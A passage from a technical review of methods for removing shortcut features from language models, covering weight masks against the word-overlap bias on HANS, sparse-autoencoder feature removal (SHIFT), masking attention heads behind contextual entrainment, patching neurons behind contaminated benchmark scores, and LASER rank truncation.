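As with images, the ordinary loss on biased data does little to penalise a mask that keeps the shortcut. The two main studies of masks for this problem therefore change the loss to give less weight to examples that the shortcut alone can solve. They first train a deliberately weak classifier, called the bias model, and record the probability β that it assigns to the correct label of each training example. An example with a low β is likely to be a conflict example.

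Liu, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *A Win-win Deal*, give the bias model only measures of word overlap, such as the share of the hypothesis's words that appear in the premise. This requires knowing the shortcut in advance. Meissner, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Debiasing Masks*, instead use weak classifiers, such as an ordinary BERT trained on only 2,000 MNLI examples or a tiny BERT with two layers. They assume that whatever a weak model can learn is a shortcut. This will sometimes be wrong, since an example can also be easy because its answer is obvious.

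The simplest loss, example reweighting, is

loss = −(1 − β) · log m,

where m is the probability that the main model gives to the correct label. Meissner and colleagues use a loss from this family, the focal loss. Liu and colleagues mainly use product of experts, which multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label and rescales the products so that they add up to 1. Training then makes this combined prediction correct, and afterwards the main model works alone.

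Suppose there are only two labels and the main model is undecided, with m = 0.5. If β is 0.9, the combined probability of the correct label is already 0.9, so there is little left to learn. On a conflict example with β = 0.1, the combined probability is 0.1. The pull on the main model (the slope of the loss with respect to the log-odds of its prediction) is 1 minus the combined probability, so it is 0.1 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. With the ordinary loss, it is 0.5 in both.

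A third loss, confidence regularization, trains the main model to imitate an ordinary model whose predictions have been flattened by raising each probability to the power 1 − β and rescaling the results. If the ordinary model gives 95% to the correct label and 2.5% to each of the other two, and β is 0.9, the target for the correct label falls to about 42%. The main model thus learns to make less confident predictions on examples that the shortcut can solve. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, this loss preserved ordinary accuracy best but produced only mild gains on conflict examples.

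### Masks over a fine-tuned BERT

Meissner and colleagues start from a BERT model they fine-tuned on MNLI. They freeze its weights and learn a mask over them, much as in the basic recipe but with the discounting loss. Training the mask takes twelve passes through the data.

The unmasked BERT scored 84.38% on MNLI and 61.97% on HANS. The best mask lowered the MNLI score to 81.85% and raised the HANS score to 68.69%. A mask trained with the ordinary loss reached 64.16% on HANS, so about a third of the gain didn't depend on the discounting. The best HANS score is still poor. At 68.69%, a model that gets every entailment right gets only about 37% of the conflict examples right, and a model that does better on those must reject some true entailments.

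There is some evidence that the mask merely made the model less likely to answer "entailment". Meissner and colleagues also collected MNLI entailments whose hypothesis contains a negation word, because models tend to associate negation with contradiction. The same mask lowered accuracy on these pairs from 78.47% to 75.58%. Since every pair in this set is an entailment, a general shift away from that answer would lower accuracy here and also raise the score on the conflict examples in HANS.

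Another possibility is that the weak bias models did not capture the negation shortcut. When the bias model was given only the hypothesis, accuracy on the negation pairs rose slightly, to 79.03%, but the HANS score was 64.26%, almost the same as with the ordinary loss. Each mask seems to weaken only the shortcut that its bias model captures. On a fact-checking test that removes cues in the wording of the claim, the scores were 64.85% and 63.37% with the two masks, against 64.08% for the unmasked model.

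The masks removed more weights from the early layers than from the late ones, and more from attention than from the feed-forward layers. Meissner and colleagues suggest that attention heads may be important in encoding the shortcut. They also note that the last layers are very specific to the task, so removing weights there probably reduces accuracy more. That alone could lead the search to remove more weights from early layers, wherever the shortcut is encoded.

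In a larger series of tests, Liu and colleagues found masks that could remove up to 70% of the weights in BERT's transformer layers, keep at least 95% of the full model's MNLI accuracy, and still do better than it on HANS. With 90% removed, performance collapsed, though some scores on a paraphrase test rose. Liu and colleagues warn against counting that rise as progress. On that test, a model that calls every pair a paraphrase scores 28.2% and one that calls no pair a paraphrase scores 71.8%, so random guessing can beat a biased model.

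### Masks compared with full retraining

Both studies also retrained the whole network with the same loss. The table gives accuracy on HANS, with accuracy on MNLI in brackets. The BERT-base results come from Meissner and colleagues and the others from Liu and colleagues, whose masks removed half of the weights. RoBERTa is closely related to BERT.

| Network and bias model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Retraining with discounting loss | Mask with discounting loss |
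|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, trained on 2,000 examples | 61.97% (84.38%) | 67.06% (81.02%) | 68.69% (81.85%) |
| BERT-base, two-layer BERT | 61.97% (84.38%) | 67.75% (83.03%) | 67.86% (82.24%) |
| BERT-large, word overlap | 69.44% (86.84%) | 76.27% (86.25%) | 75.40% (85.47%) |
| RoBERTa-base, word overlap | 68.33% (87.14%) | 76.15% (86.56%) | 75.17% (85.40%) |

In every row, the mask comes within two points of retraining on HANS. Deleting weights is thus about as effective as changing them, with the advantage that one can later remove or replace the mask.

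Liu and colleagues also trained masks over BERT before any fine-tuning on the inference task. With up to half of the weights removed, the result was about as good as a BERT fine-tuned with product of experts. The original network wasn't solving the task, so the search must have assembled a classifier out of what general language training had left there. A mask over a fine-tuned network may do some of the same. This weakens the case that the fine-tuned network already contained a syntactic solution, though Liu and colleagues say that it contains subnetworks that "already encode a less biased solution". Starting from the fine-tuned network did help, especially on HANS, and 20,000 steps of fine-tuning, roughly 55% of the full run, were enough to get most of that benefit.

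Liu and colleagues also found subnetworks that scored nearly 100% on HANS, which they call "almost unbiased". These searches used HANS training pairs, which come from the same templates as the test pairs. McCoy and colleagues had already taken BERT to 100% by adding 30,000 pairs of this kind to MNLI, but their follow-up tests suggest that some of this gain came from learning the templates. In one test, they left out the training pairs whose passive premise entails the hypothesis and kept those whose passive premise doesn't. The model then got every pair of the omitted kind wrong, although ordinary BERT gets them all right. It had apparently learned to answer "no" after any passive premise. On comparisons ("the cat is not more nasty than the dog"), which HANS doesn't contain, the added pairs raised accuracy on conflict examples from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33%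 for long ones.

A very high score can be a reason for suspicion. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports that when the search for pruned subnetworks did not also test them against adversarially chosen masks, they often scored near 100%, well above the full model, but misrepresented how that model worked.

### Ordinary compression can strengthen the shortcut

In *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding* (2021), Du, Mukherjee and colleagues tested how pruning a network only to make it smaller affects its reliance on shortcuts. They removed BERT's smallest weights during fine-tuning, using the ordinary loss. With 20% removed, accuracy on MNLI was 84.4%, against 84.2% for the full model, but accuracy on HANS fell from 59.8% to 55.5%. With 70% removed, accuracy was 81.8% on MNLI and 52.2% on HANS, where always answering "entailment"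 would do almost as well.

Deleting whole attention heads had a similar effect. Without 28 of its 144 heads, BERT lost at most 0.2 points on MNLI, but its HANS score fell to between 53.7% and 55.5%. Smaller networks trained to imitate BERT scored about 51% on HANS.

Liu and colleagues found instead that pruning with the ordinary loss slightly improved HANS scores, even when they too removed the smallest weights. The ordinary-loss mask of Meissner and colleagues gave a similar result. Longer training may explain part of the difference, since Du and colleagues note that it can by itself improve results on tests like HANS. Du and colleagues trained every model for five passes, while Liu and colleagues gave the ordinary BERT three passes on MNLI and the pruned networks five, and Meissner and colleagues gave their masks twelve. Longer training is a less likely explanation for the larger gains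 from the discounting loss, because full retraining with that loss produces them too.

### Tests on newer models

All of these masks are for models that are small by current standards, such as BERT-base, which has about 110 million parameters. Weight masks for this shortcut don't seem to have been applied to the language models of 2025 and 2026. Recent work on the problem often still uses BERT and tends to change something other than the weights. For example, *DBR* (2025) hides the shortcut words in the input and trains the model to give similar predictions with and without them.

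*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for shortcuts. A language model proposes surface patterns as small programs, such as a test for the word "never", and the method checks whether editing a pattern out of the text changes the classifier's answer. Patterns that do are used to define the groups for refitting the last layer, as in the image work of Kirichenko and colleagues. The method found the word-overlap shortcut without having it specified in advance and improved the accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa on HANS by up to 12.58 points.

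Larger models can rely on the same shortcut. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), LLaMA and Qwen models fine-tuned on a small part of MNLI got only 39.2% and 45.1% of the HANS conflict examples right. Training that used plain-language statements about the task raised these scores to 47.5% and 50.3%.

The strongest models may rely less on word overlap, leaving less of the shortcut to remove. *JustLogic* (2025), a test of deductive reasoning since updated with newer models, also has a word-overlap shortcut. On questions where overlap can't help, weaker models lost a good deal of accuracy but GPT-5.5 lost very little, so GPT-5.5's lead over Llama3-70B grew from 24.2 to 34.1 points.

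### When the sentence pattern is the shortcut

The work on HANS treats sentence structure as the core feature. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, show that it can also be a shortcut. They study syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, noun. If questions about geography usually follow one template in the training data, a model can learn to treat that template as a sign of the topic. In their opening example, a model that answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"

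To study this under control, they took pairs of names and facts from Wikipedia, such as a place and its country, and assigned each kind of relation its own template. The wording was deliberately neutral. The template for countries, for instance, reads "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with". They fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open language models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, on 21,606 such sentences. Then they measured how often the models completed a pair correctly, using either the template that belonged to its relation or one from another subject area. These are the results for the instruction-tuned 13-billion-parameter model:

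| Wording | Own template | Template from another area |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 84% | 50% |

The smaller models showed much the same drop on the first three rows, so greater size didn't remove the effect. Shaib and colleagues take the antonym row to mean that syntax can override meaning. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because their antonym version of the country template, "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with", arguably still describes an association. The random-word row also counts against a strong version of their claim, because if the sequence of parts of speech were enough, nonsense in the right pattern should have worked.

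Another difficulty is that the neutral wording doesn't specify which fact about the subject the model should supply, so the template is the only clue. When a sentence about Catalonia used the template that training had tied to categories of things, the model completed it with "province", which counted as wrong because the expected answer was "Spain". The experiment shows that models readily learn to use sentence patterns as cues, but it made the patterns unusually informative.

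Shaib and colleagues also tested models as released, with prompts from a public collection of training tasks, including sentence inference. For each item, they counted the templates with which the model had already answered correctly as the item's own area, and the remaining templates as another area. When synonyms replaced the prompt's wording, OLMo-2-7B scored 61% with templates from the item's own area and 46% with the others. GPT-4o fell from 44% to 21%, while Llama-4-Maverick hardly changed, at 84% and 81%. A model that is sensitive to wording for any reason would show a drop under this definition of area. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o and Llama-4 results speculative, since nobody outside the companies can confirm what those models trained on. They tested no reasoning models.

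Despite these reservations, the study shows that the aim of letting syntax dominate is ambiguous. On HANS, the useful syntax is the structure that indicates who did what to whom, which a model must combine with the words. But a sequence of parts of speech is also syntax, and a model can link it directly to an answer without working out who did what. The BERT model that rejected every hypothesis after a passive premise had done this, and a mask search on similar data could keep the weights for the same rule. A better test would use each sentence pattern with both labels and in several subject areas, and would include patterns absent from the search data. After "The doctor was paid by the actor", the masked model would have to accept "The actor paid the doctor" and reject "The doctor paid the actor".

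## Language models: switching off features and attention heads that carry a shortcut

A search over weights can remove a shortcut without anyone knowing what the removed weights did, but it needs some sign that the shortcut is wrong, such as conflict examples or a deliberately weak classifier. Some researchers who work on language models instead find the part that carries the shortcut and then switch it off. This can work even when the training data contain no conflict examples, if someone can recognize the shortcut inside the model.

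### Sparse autoencoder features

Single neurons are hard to recognize as anything, because most of them respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites a model's activations in more readable units. It approximates an activation vector x as a weighted sum of fixed directions:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε.

The directions v₁, v₂ and so on are the features, which are the same for every input. The weights f₁, f₂ and so on depend on the input, b is a constant, and ε is the part of x that the autoencoder doesn't capture. Training makes ε small while penalizing the total size of the weights, so only a few features are active at once. Setting one weight to zero removes that feature from x. This is a mask in a new coordinate system, like the one that worked for the two-unit network, though the new coordinates aren't guaranteed to line up with the shortcut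 and the core feature.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders for every layer of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as the activation had coordinates, but the part it failed to reconstruct, ε, still accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance. They asked machine-learning researchers to rate the interpretability of neurons and features from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen neurons averaged 32.6, and randomly chosen features averaged 52.8. Among the units that mattered most for the task described next, neurons averaged 36.0 and features 81.5.

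### SHIFT: removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues used these features in a method called SHIFT (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). They tested it on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. To build the classifier, they averaged Pythia's activations over each biography and fitted a logistic regression to the averages, leaving the language model unchanged.

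SHIFT begins by estimating how much each feature affects the classifier's answers. Let m be the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. If a feature has activation a, removing it changes m by roughly

−a · ∂m/∂a,

which is the change a straight line would predict. A single backward pass through the network gives this slope for many features together, whereas removing features one at a time would require a separate run for each. Because the true relation is curved, Marks and colleagues took the slope at ten points between a and zero. They kept the features whose estimated effect passed a threshold, which left 67.

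A person then reads the passages in which each of these features is most active and the words whose probabilities change most when it is removed. One feature was active on female-related words in women's biographies and made "husband" and "née" more likely, so the researchers marked it as irrelevant to profession. They kept another that was active on "nurse" and "RN". They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant, and SHIFT sets those to zero whenever the model runs.

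The optional last step refits the logistic regression. It resembles the last-layer refit used on image classifiers, except that it reuses the original biased biographies. The refit would learn gender again without the removal step, which takes out most of the gender information and leaves profession as the best predictor.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
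| Similarity to chosen keywords | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with refit | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Removing 55 neurons, chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Removing 55 features, chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The gender column gives the share of answers that matched the person's gender, counting "professor" as a match for a man and "nurse" for a woman, so the ideal is 50%. Because the four groups are the same size, accuracy on the conflict examples (female professors and male nurses) equals the profession score minus the gender score plus 50. It rose from 24.5% to 84.5% with SHIFT and to 91.1% after the refit. Accuracy on the other biographies fell from 99.3% to 92.5% with SHIFT and recovered to 95.1% after the refit. By the same arithmetic, the worst-group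 score for the 55 features chosen with gender labels should be at least 68.4%, so the reported 62.9% may be an error or come from a different sample.

Concept bottleneck probing, the keyword method in the table, also works without conflict examples. Its classifier uses only how similar a biography is to each of twenty words, such as "hospital" and "tenure". Users have to name the core feature in advance, but they don't have to identify the shortcut.

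Marks and colleagues abandoned a version of SHIFT that used neurons, because they could interpret almost none of them. But their neurons were coordinates of the residual stream and of the layers' outputs. Arora and colleagues needed far fewer units when they used the hidden activations inside feed-forward layers, so the poor result for neurons may be partly due to which activations Marks and colleagues chose.

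### Later tests of SHIFT

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) repeated the biography test on two larger models, Gemma-2-2B (2 billion parameters) and Gemma-2-9B (9 billion).

| Method | 2B: profession | 2B: worst group | 9B: profession | 9B: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.6% | 4.1% | 70.8% | 23.4% |
| SHIFT | 72.8% | 43.7% | 77.1% | 67.9% |
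| SHIFT with refit | 94.2% | 92.4% | 96.0% | 90.3% |
| Similarity to chosen keywords | 90.1% | 86.8% | 94.7% | 91.5% |
| Sparse linear classifier on features | 90.5% | 87.5% | 95.0% | 91.0% |
| Training on balanced data | 95.1% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 90.5% |

Removing the features produced most of the improvement on Pythia, but refitting the classifier produced most of it on the Gemma models. For the 2-billion-parameter model, removal alone lowered the gender score from 79.5% to 51.6%, close to the ideal, but raised profession accuracy by only about three points. The classifier no longer relied on gender, but it had never learned to give profession enough weight. Refitting corrected this, so the information about profession must already have been in the model's activations. On the larger model, SHIFT beat the simpler methods by only about one point of profession accuracy.

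Yin and colleagues also propose a faster way to rank features, called CircuitLasso. It fits a regression that predicts the label from one layer's features, with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero, and ranks the features by coefficient size. A person still picks out the gender features by hand. With a refit, profession accuracy was 95.1% and 96.9%, slightly above SHIFT. On the larger model, the computation took 125 seconds instead of 1,056, not counting the time spent reading features. For this task, measuring each feature's causal effect does not seem essential.

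That may not hold for other shortcuts. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) removed features from Gemma-2-9B to reduce demographic stereotypes. Choosing features by their estimated effect on the output worked for stereotypes linking professions with race and gender, and the model could still recognize the demographic associations of names. For stereotypes about education, choosing features by correlation worked better.

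Other researchers have turned SHIFT into an automatic test of autoencoders. In *SAEBench* (2025), a probe trained to predict the shortcut selects the features, in place of a person. The score is

(A_removed − A_biased) / (A_balanced − A_biased),

where the three terms are the accuracies of the classifier after removal, of the original biased classifier, and of one trained on balanced data. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means that removal did as well as balanced training. Applied to the SHIFT results above without the refit, the formula gives 0.86 for Pythia, 0.13 for the smaller Gemma model and 0.25 for the larger one. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same procedure to evaluate combinations of autoencoders. The automatic version is convenient for comparisons, but the probe needs a gender label for each training biography, and SHIFT was meant to do without such labels.

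An online critique, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, argues that the biographies are too easy a test. Gender shows up in words such as "she" and in first names, so an autoencoder that detected only individual words could still do well. Marks and colleagues describe many of the features they found as detectors of gendered pronouns or names. The critique faults the data set and does not conclude that SHIFT is a bad method. The word-overlap shortcut in sentence inference would be a harder test, because it is a relation between two sentences and no single word reveals it.

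### Attention heads that favor whatever is in the prompt

Shortcuts can also arise from the way a model uses its prompt. If the sentence "Paris is part of France" comes before the question "Which country is Tokyo in?", a language model gives "France" a higher probability than it would for the question alone. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) introduced the term contextual entrainment for this tendency to favor words merely because they appear in the prompt. It also described how to learn a mask that finds the heads responsible among the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B.

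Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended this to whole sentences. They measured how much the average log-probability per token of a sentence, offered as an answer, rises when that sentence is also in the prompt. They found the effect across 26 models. In the six models they used for the masking experiments (the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B), the average rise was 2.02, which makes each token about 7.5 times as likely on average.

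To find the heads, Liu and Chu used the basic recipe with one multiplier per head and the loss

log(1 + e^(C − R)) + D + 2 · (average probability of removing a head).

C is the average log-probability per token of the context sentence, and R is the same average for the answer the model gives without context. Both are measured with the context in the prompt, so the first term falls as the model returns to its original answer. D measures how much the mask changes the model's predictions when there is no context. The last term penalizes removing heads because the aim is to find the few that carry the shortcut, whereas the basic recipe penalizes keeping weights. The search doesn't require correct answers, since its target is the model's original answer.

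They trained a separate mask for each of 16 relations, such as a city and its country. They then selected the heads that at least eight of these masks had removed, which were 2% to 4% of the heads in each model. The table shows accuracy on factual questions and the percentage-point change from masking, averaged over the six models.

| Heads switched off | Entrainment | Accuracy without context | Accuracy with distracting context |
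|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 77.5% | 60.7% |
| Random heads, as many as the shared ones | 2.01 | −4.1 | −1.8 |
| Shared heads | 1.11 | −2.3 | +3.8 |
| Heads from each relation's own mask | 0.05 | −6.8 | +1.4 |

Removing the same number of random heads left entrainment almost unchanged and lowered accuracy more, which is good evidence that the shared heads in particular matter. But the distracting sentence had lowered accuracy by nearly 17 points, and masking the shared heads recovered fewer than four of those points. Other heads may compensate for the masked ones, or the vote among the 16 masks may have left out heads that matter for only a few relations.

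The benefit also varied widely between models. With distracting context, the instruction-tuned Llama model's accuracy rose from 77.7% to 82.2%, almost its score without any context. The base Gemma model's rose only from 7.8% to 9.3%, less than the 10.4% it reached with random heads removed, and it lost 8.7 points without context. Using a separate mask for each relation nearly eliminated entrainment but reduced accuracy more than removing the shared heads did. The random control matched only the number of shared heads, so it can't show how much accuracy would fall if the same number of heads as in the separate masks were removed at random.

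A larger problem is that repeating material from the prompt is often correct, as when a model completes "John gave a book to" with the earlier name "Mary". In Liu and Chu's tests, the context never contained the right answer, and the term D protects only predictions made without context. A mask that made the model ignore the context sentence would therefore score very well. Checking whether the mask removes only the shortcut would also require tests on passages that contain the answer next to a distracting sentence.

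### Shortcut neurons in contaminated models

Contamination, the presence of test questions in training data, can inflate a model's benchmark score. In *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis*, Zhu, Tu and colleagues (2025) looked for the neurons behind these inflated scores. They fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B on data mixtures that included half the test questions from GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and trained other copies on mixtures with none of those questions.

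They located the neurons in two ways. First, they compared a contaminated and a clean model on the same questions and measured how much each neuron's activation differed. Second, they patched groups of 512 neighboring neurons, replacing their activations with those of the original model before fine-tuning. For each new token, they ran the original model on the text so far and copied the group's activations into the tested model, which then predicted the next token. A group scored highly if patching lowered the contaminated model's accuracy but not the clean model's.

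About 5,000 neurons were enough to bring a contaminated model down to roughly the level of a clean one. That is 1.4% of the neurons in LLaMA2-7B and 1.1% of those in Mistral-7B. Patching more than 20,000 harmed both kinds of model. These are the scores of the LLaMA2-7B versions on the leaked half of the test:

| Added to the training data | Before patching | After patching |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 18.5% | 18.5% |
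| Leaked test questions, once | 40.5% | 27.0% |
| Leaked test questions, five times | 80.0% | 30.2% |
| General instructions only | 20.2% | 21.5% |
| GSM8K training questions | 35.0% | 28.5% |

Since the replacement activations come from the original model, patching might undo fine-tuning, including any real skill the model gained. The model in the last row had never seen the test questions but still lost 6.5 points of its 16.5-point gain, which is some reason to worry. Zhu and colleagues attribute those 6.5 points to familiarity with the benchmark's format, but their test can't show whether the model lost that familiarity or real skill.

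Results on MAWPS, another set of math problems, are more reassuring, because patching removed most of the gain from repeated training on MAWPS itself but almost none of the gain from training on a related set called SVAMP. The original model scored 29.1% on MAWPS. A model trained five times on MAWPS scored 83.2%, which fell to 38.5% after patching. A model trained on SVAMP scored 37.8%, and still scored 37.0% after patching. In both cases, the researchers patched neurons they had located using GSM8K.

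When Zhu and colleagues patched the models fine-tuned for the GSM8K experiment, the models' scores on other tests also changed. Scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, changed by at most 1.7 points, but the changes on MAWPS ranged from −3.7 to +5.4 points. The method also requires the original model, which the researchers assume to be uncontaminated, and the neurons to patch differ considerably between architectures. Patching is meant to give a more accurate estimate of what a model can do and doesn't make the model better at math.

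### Someone has to recognize the shortcut

Each of these methods depends on a person who can tell the shortcut from the core feature. Liu and Chu had to define entrainment before they could write a loss that suppresses it. Zhu and colleagues had to create models with a known kind of contamination. With SHIFT, the person only has to recognize a shortcut feature when they see it. Marks and colleagues describe the method as working without advance knowledge of the unwanted signal, but they had planted the gender shortcut in their experiment themselves. The experiment would be more convincing if the people judging the features did not know which shortcut the training data contained.

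Even a careful judge can miss a shortcut, because it may lie in ε, the part of the activations that the autoencoder does not capture, or in features the judge can't interpret. Recognizing what a feature responds to may also not be enough to decide whether to remove it. A feature for hospital words helps the classifier separate nurses from most professors, but it would mislead the classifier about a professor of medicine. The right choice depends on which biographies the classifier will be used on, and the judge can't learn that from the passages that activate the feature.

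## Truncating feed-forward layers to weaken word associations

Low-rank truncation can remove a shortcut without anyone having to recognize it first. Researchers delete the smallest singular components of a weight matrix, regardless of what they compute, and keep the deletion if the model then answers more questions correctly. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) reported in *The Truth is in There* that this method, which they called layer-selective rank reduction (LASER), can raise a language model's accuracy without further training, sometimes by a lot.

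### How LASER chooses what to delete

A LASER edit has three settings: the type of matrix, the layer, and the fraction ρ of the matrix's rank to keep. The rank is the number of nonzero singular components. If a matrix can have at most d of them, LASER keeps the k largest, where k is ρ·d rounded down. No matrix of rank k is closer to the original than the result. With d = 4,096 and ρ = 0.01, LASER keeps 40 components.

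Sharma and colleagues first tried truncating every type of matrix in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. Removing most of an attention matrix's rank did little harm, but it also helped little. Truncating feed-forward matrices did harm in the early layers and helped from about layer 20 onwards. They therefore limited most later searches to the two matrices in each feed-forward layer, one leading into the hidden neurons and one leading out. The seven fractions they list, from 0.9 down to 0.01, give 392 possible edits for GPT-J. They tried the edits on 20% of each task's questions and tested the best one on the remaining 80%.

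| Task | Answer | GPT-J | GPT-J with LASER | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B with LASER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact (facts) | Open | 13.1% | 24.0% | 35.6% | 37.6% |
| WikidataQA (facts) | Open | 51.8% | 65.9% | 59.5% | 62.0% |
| HotPotQA (harder questions) | Open | 19.6% | 19.5% | 16.5% | 17.2% |
| Profession from a biography | One of eight | 75.6% | 82.1% | 85.0% | 86.7% |
| Gender from a biography | One of two | 70.9% | 97.5% | 75.5% | 88.4% |
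| FEVER (checking claims) | True or false | 50.2% | 56.2% | 59.3% | 64.5% |
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | True or false | 54.9% | 55.6% | 50.5% | 56.2% |
| Epistemic reasoning | Entailment or not | 37.1% | 38.3% | 44.8% | 63.4% |

Few of these tasks test reasoning in the ordinary sense. GPT-J improved most at telling whether a biography describes a man or a woman, while its performance hardly changed on HotPotQA, whose questions often require combining several facts.

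The best edit also differed between tasks. For GPT-J, it kept 1% of the rank in the last layer on CounterFact, 1% in a middle layer on gender, and 80% in an early layer on TruthfulQA. If one set of components were responsible for guessing from word statistics in general, the best edit should have targeted those components each time. A user with a mixture of questions would also need to know each question's task before choosing the edit.

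### What the deleted components were doing

CounterFact tests whether a model can complete facts, such as the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux. On the questions that GPT-J got right only after truncation, its original answer had often begun with "the", "a" or "of". Most of these facts appear rarely in its training text. When Sharma and colleagues kept only the small components of the matrix instead, the model produced either generic words again or a wrong answer of the right type, such as another language. They hypothesize that the large and small components favor different answers, and that the conflict between them produces a generic word. They call the evidence about wrong answers of the right type anecdotal.

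Truncation made GPT-J slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Truncating the matrices leading into the hidden neurons raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, from 4.8 to 5.0. That makes sense, because "the" is often the correct word after "located in".

Much of the benefit may come from weakening what a late layer adds to the residual stream, whether or not this is done by removing singular components. Setting the smallest individual weights of the late feed-forward matrices to zero improved CounterFact accuracy about as much as truncation did. Deleting a whole layer could also work better than leaving it intact, though not as well as truncating it.

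### A task with a known association

Chen and colleagues wanted to know why associations like "in the" end up in feed-forward layers, so they built an artificial task in which they knew the association in advance. The alphabet has 65 characters plus a noise token, and one of the characters is the trigger. For each sequence, they draw a correct character at random, say "m". After every trigger in that sequence, the next symbol is either "m" or the noise token, each with probability 0.5. The remaining characters follow the statistics of Shakespeare's text. The sequence ends on a trigger, and the model has to predict the next symbol.

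The correct character changes with every sequence, so the model can predict it only from what followed earlier triggers. The noise token is always the same, so the model can predict it from the trigger alone. The Mary example contrasts the same two kinds of prediction.

A trained two-layer transformer gave the noise token a probability of about 0.5, as the training data require. Deleting the second feed-forward layer raised the probability of the correct character to about 0.98. Deleting the first one instead made the model predict the noise token with high probability.

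This separation is unusually clean, but the full model was not wrong to predict the noise token. Half of its training sequences continued with that token, and the masked model would almost always be wrong on those sequences. Deletion counts as an improvement because the researchers tested on sequences without noise. Similarly, a language model that predicts "the" after "to" is not making a mistake, because "the" often follows "to" in its training text.

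Where the association was stored also depended on the architecture. When the second feed-forward layer was linear, deleting the first one worked better. With no feed-forward layers, truncating an attention matrix to 5% of its rank helped a little, but truncating it to 1% ruined the model. Chen and colleagues also study a simplified model without feed-forward layers, with a single matrix and two possible inputs. They prove that the noise association ends up in the smallest singular component, so truncation removes it and leaves the correct answers. This supports the idea behind LASER, although LASER usually truncates feed-forward layers, which this model lacks.

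### Why training puts the association in the feed-forward layer

The explanation starts with the first step of training, in a simplified model with one attention layer and one linear feed-forward layer. All the trainable weights start at zero, so the model gives each of the N + 1 symbols the same probability, 1/(N + 1). Gradient descent then raises a symbol's score in proportion to how much more often it is the answer than the model predicted.

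The noise token is the answer in a share α of the sequences, whereas any particular character is the answer in only (1 − α)/N of them. With N = 65 and α = 0.5, the push is 0.5 − 0.015 = 0.485 for the noise token and about −0.007 for each character. The feed-forward layer reads the last symbol, which is always the trigger, so it receives this push in full. The attention layer begins by averaging over the whole sequence, where any one symbol makes up only about 1/N of the total, and this dilutes the push. Theorem 1 compares the two. After one step, the lead of the noise token over its nearest rival is approximately

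η_f · α from the feed-forward layer, and η_v · α/N from the attention layer,

where η_f and η_v are the learning rates. If these are equal, the feed-forward layer contributes about 65 times as much in this example. It also needs fewer data. A number of sequences that barely grows with N gives it a reliable signal, while the attention layer needs on the order of N sequences. But with enough data and a learning rate N times larger, the attention layer would learn the association as well. The theorem describes where training tends to put it, and doesn't show that it has to go there.

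Theorem 2 applies once the feed-forward layer predicts the noise. It assumes unlimited data and analyzes one training step on the weights that determine attention scores. After that step, positions just after a trigger have higher attention scores than all other positions, and among the positions after a trigger, the correct character scores higher than the noise token. The guaranteed differences in score are tiny, on the order of 1/N³ and 1/N⁴, so the theorem establishes the direction of learning but little about its strength. The trained two-layer model did show the full effect, with its second attention layer attending almost only to correct characters. A model first trained without noise attended to every token that followed a trigger, then learned to avoid the noise token when the researchers fine-tuned it on noisy sequences.

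In a related derivation, Chen and colleagues explain why attention avoids the noise token. By this stage, the attention layer raises the noise token's score whichever token it attends to, but it does so less when it attends to the noise token itself, because that token is rarer in the sequences than an ordinary character. While the model still predicts noise too seldom, gradient descent shifts attention away from the noise token and toward tokens that raise the noise score more. They acknowledge that the result would reverse if the noise token were the more frequent one. This seriously limits the comparison with English, where "the" is far more common than "Mary" or "Spain".

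### "Madrid is located in"

Chen and colleagues then turned to Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters and 16 layers. They gave it the words "Madrid is located in" and kept 1.25% of the rank of one matrix in its last feed-forward layer. These are the probabilities of the five likeliest next words:

| Next word | Full model | After truncation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.499 | 0.027 | 0.05 |
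| "Spain" | 0.079 | 0.300 | 3.8 |
| "a" | 0.069 | 0.002 | 0.03 |
| "southern" | 0.023 | 0.044 | 1.9 |
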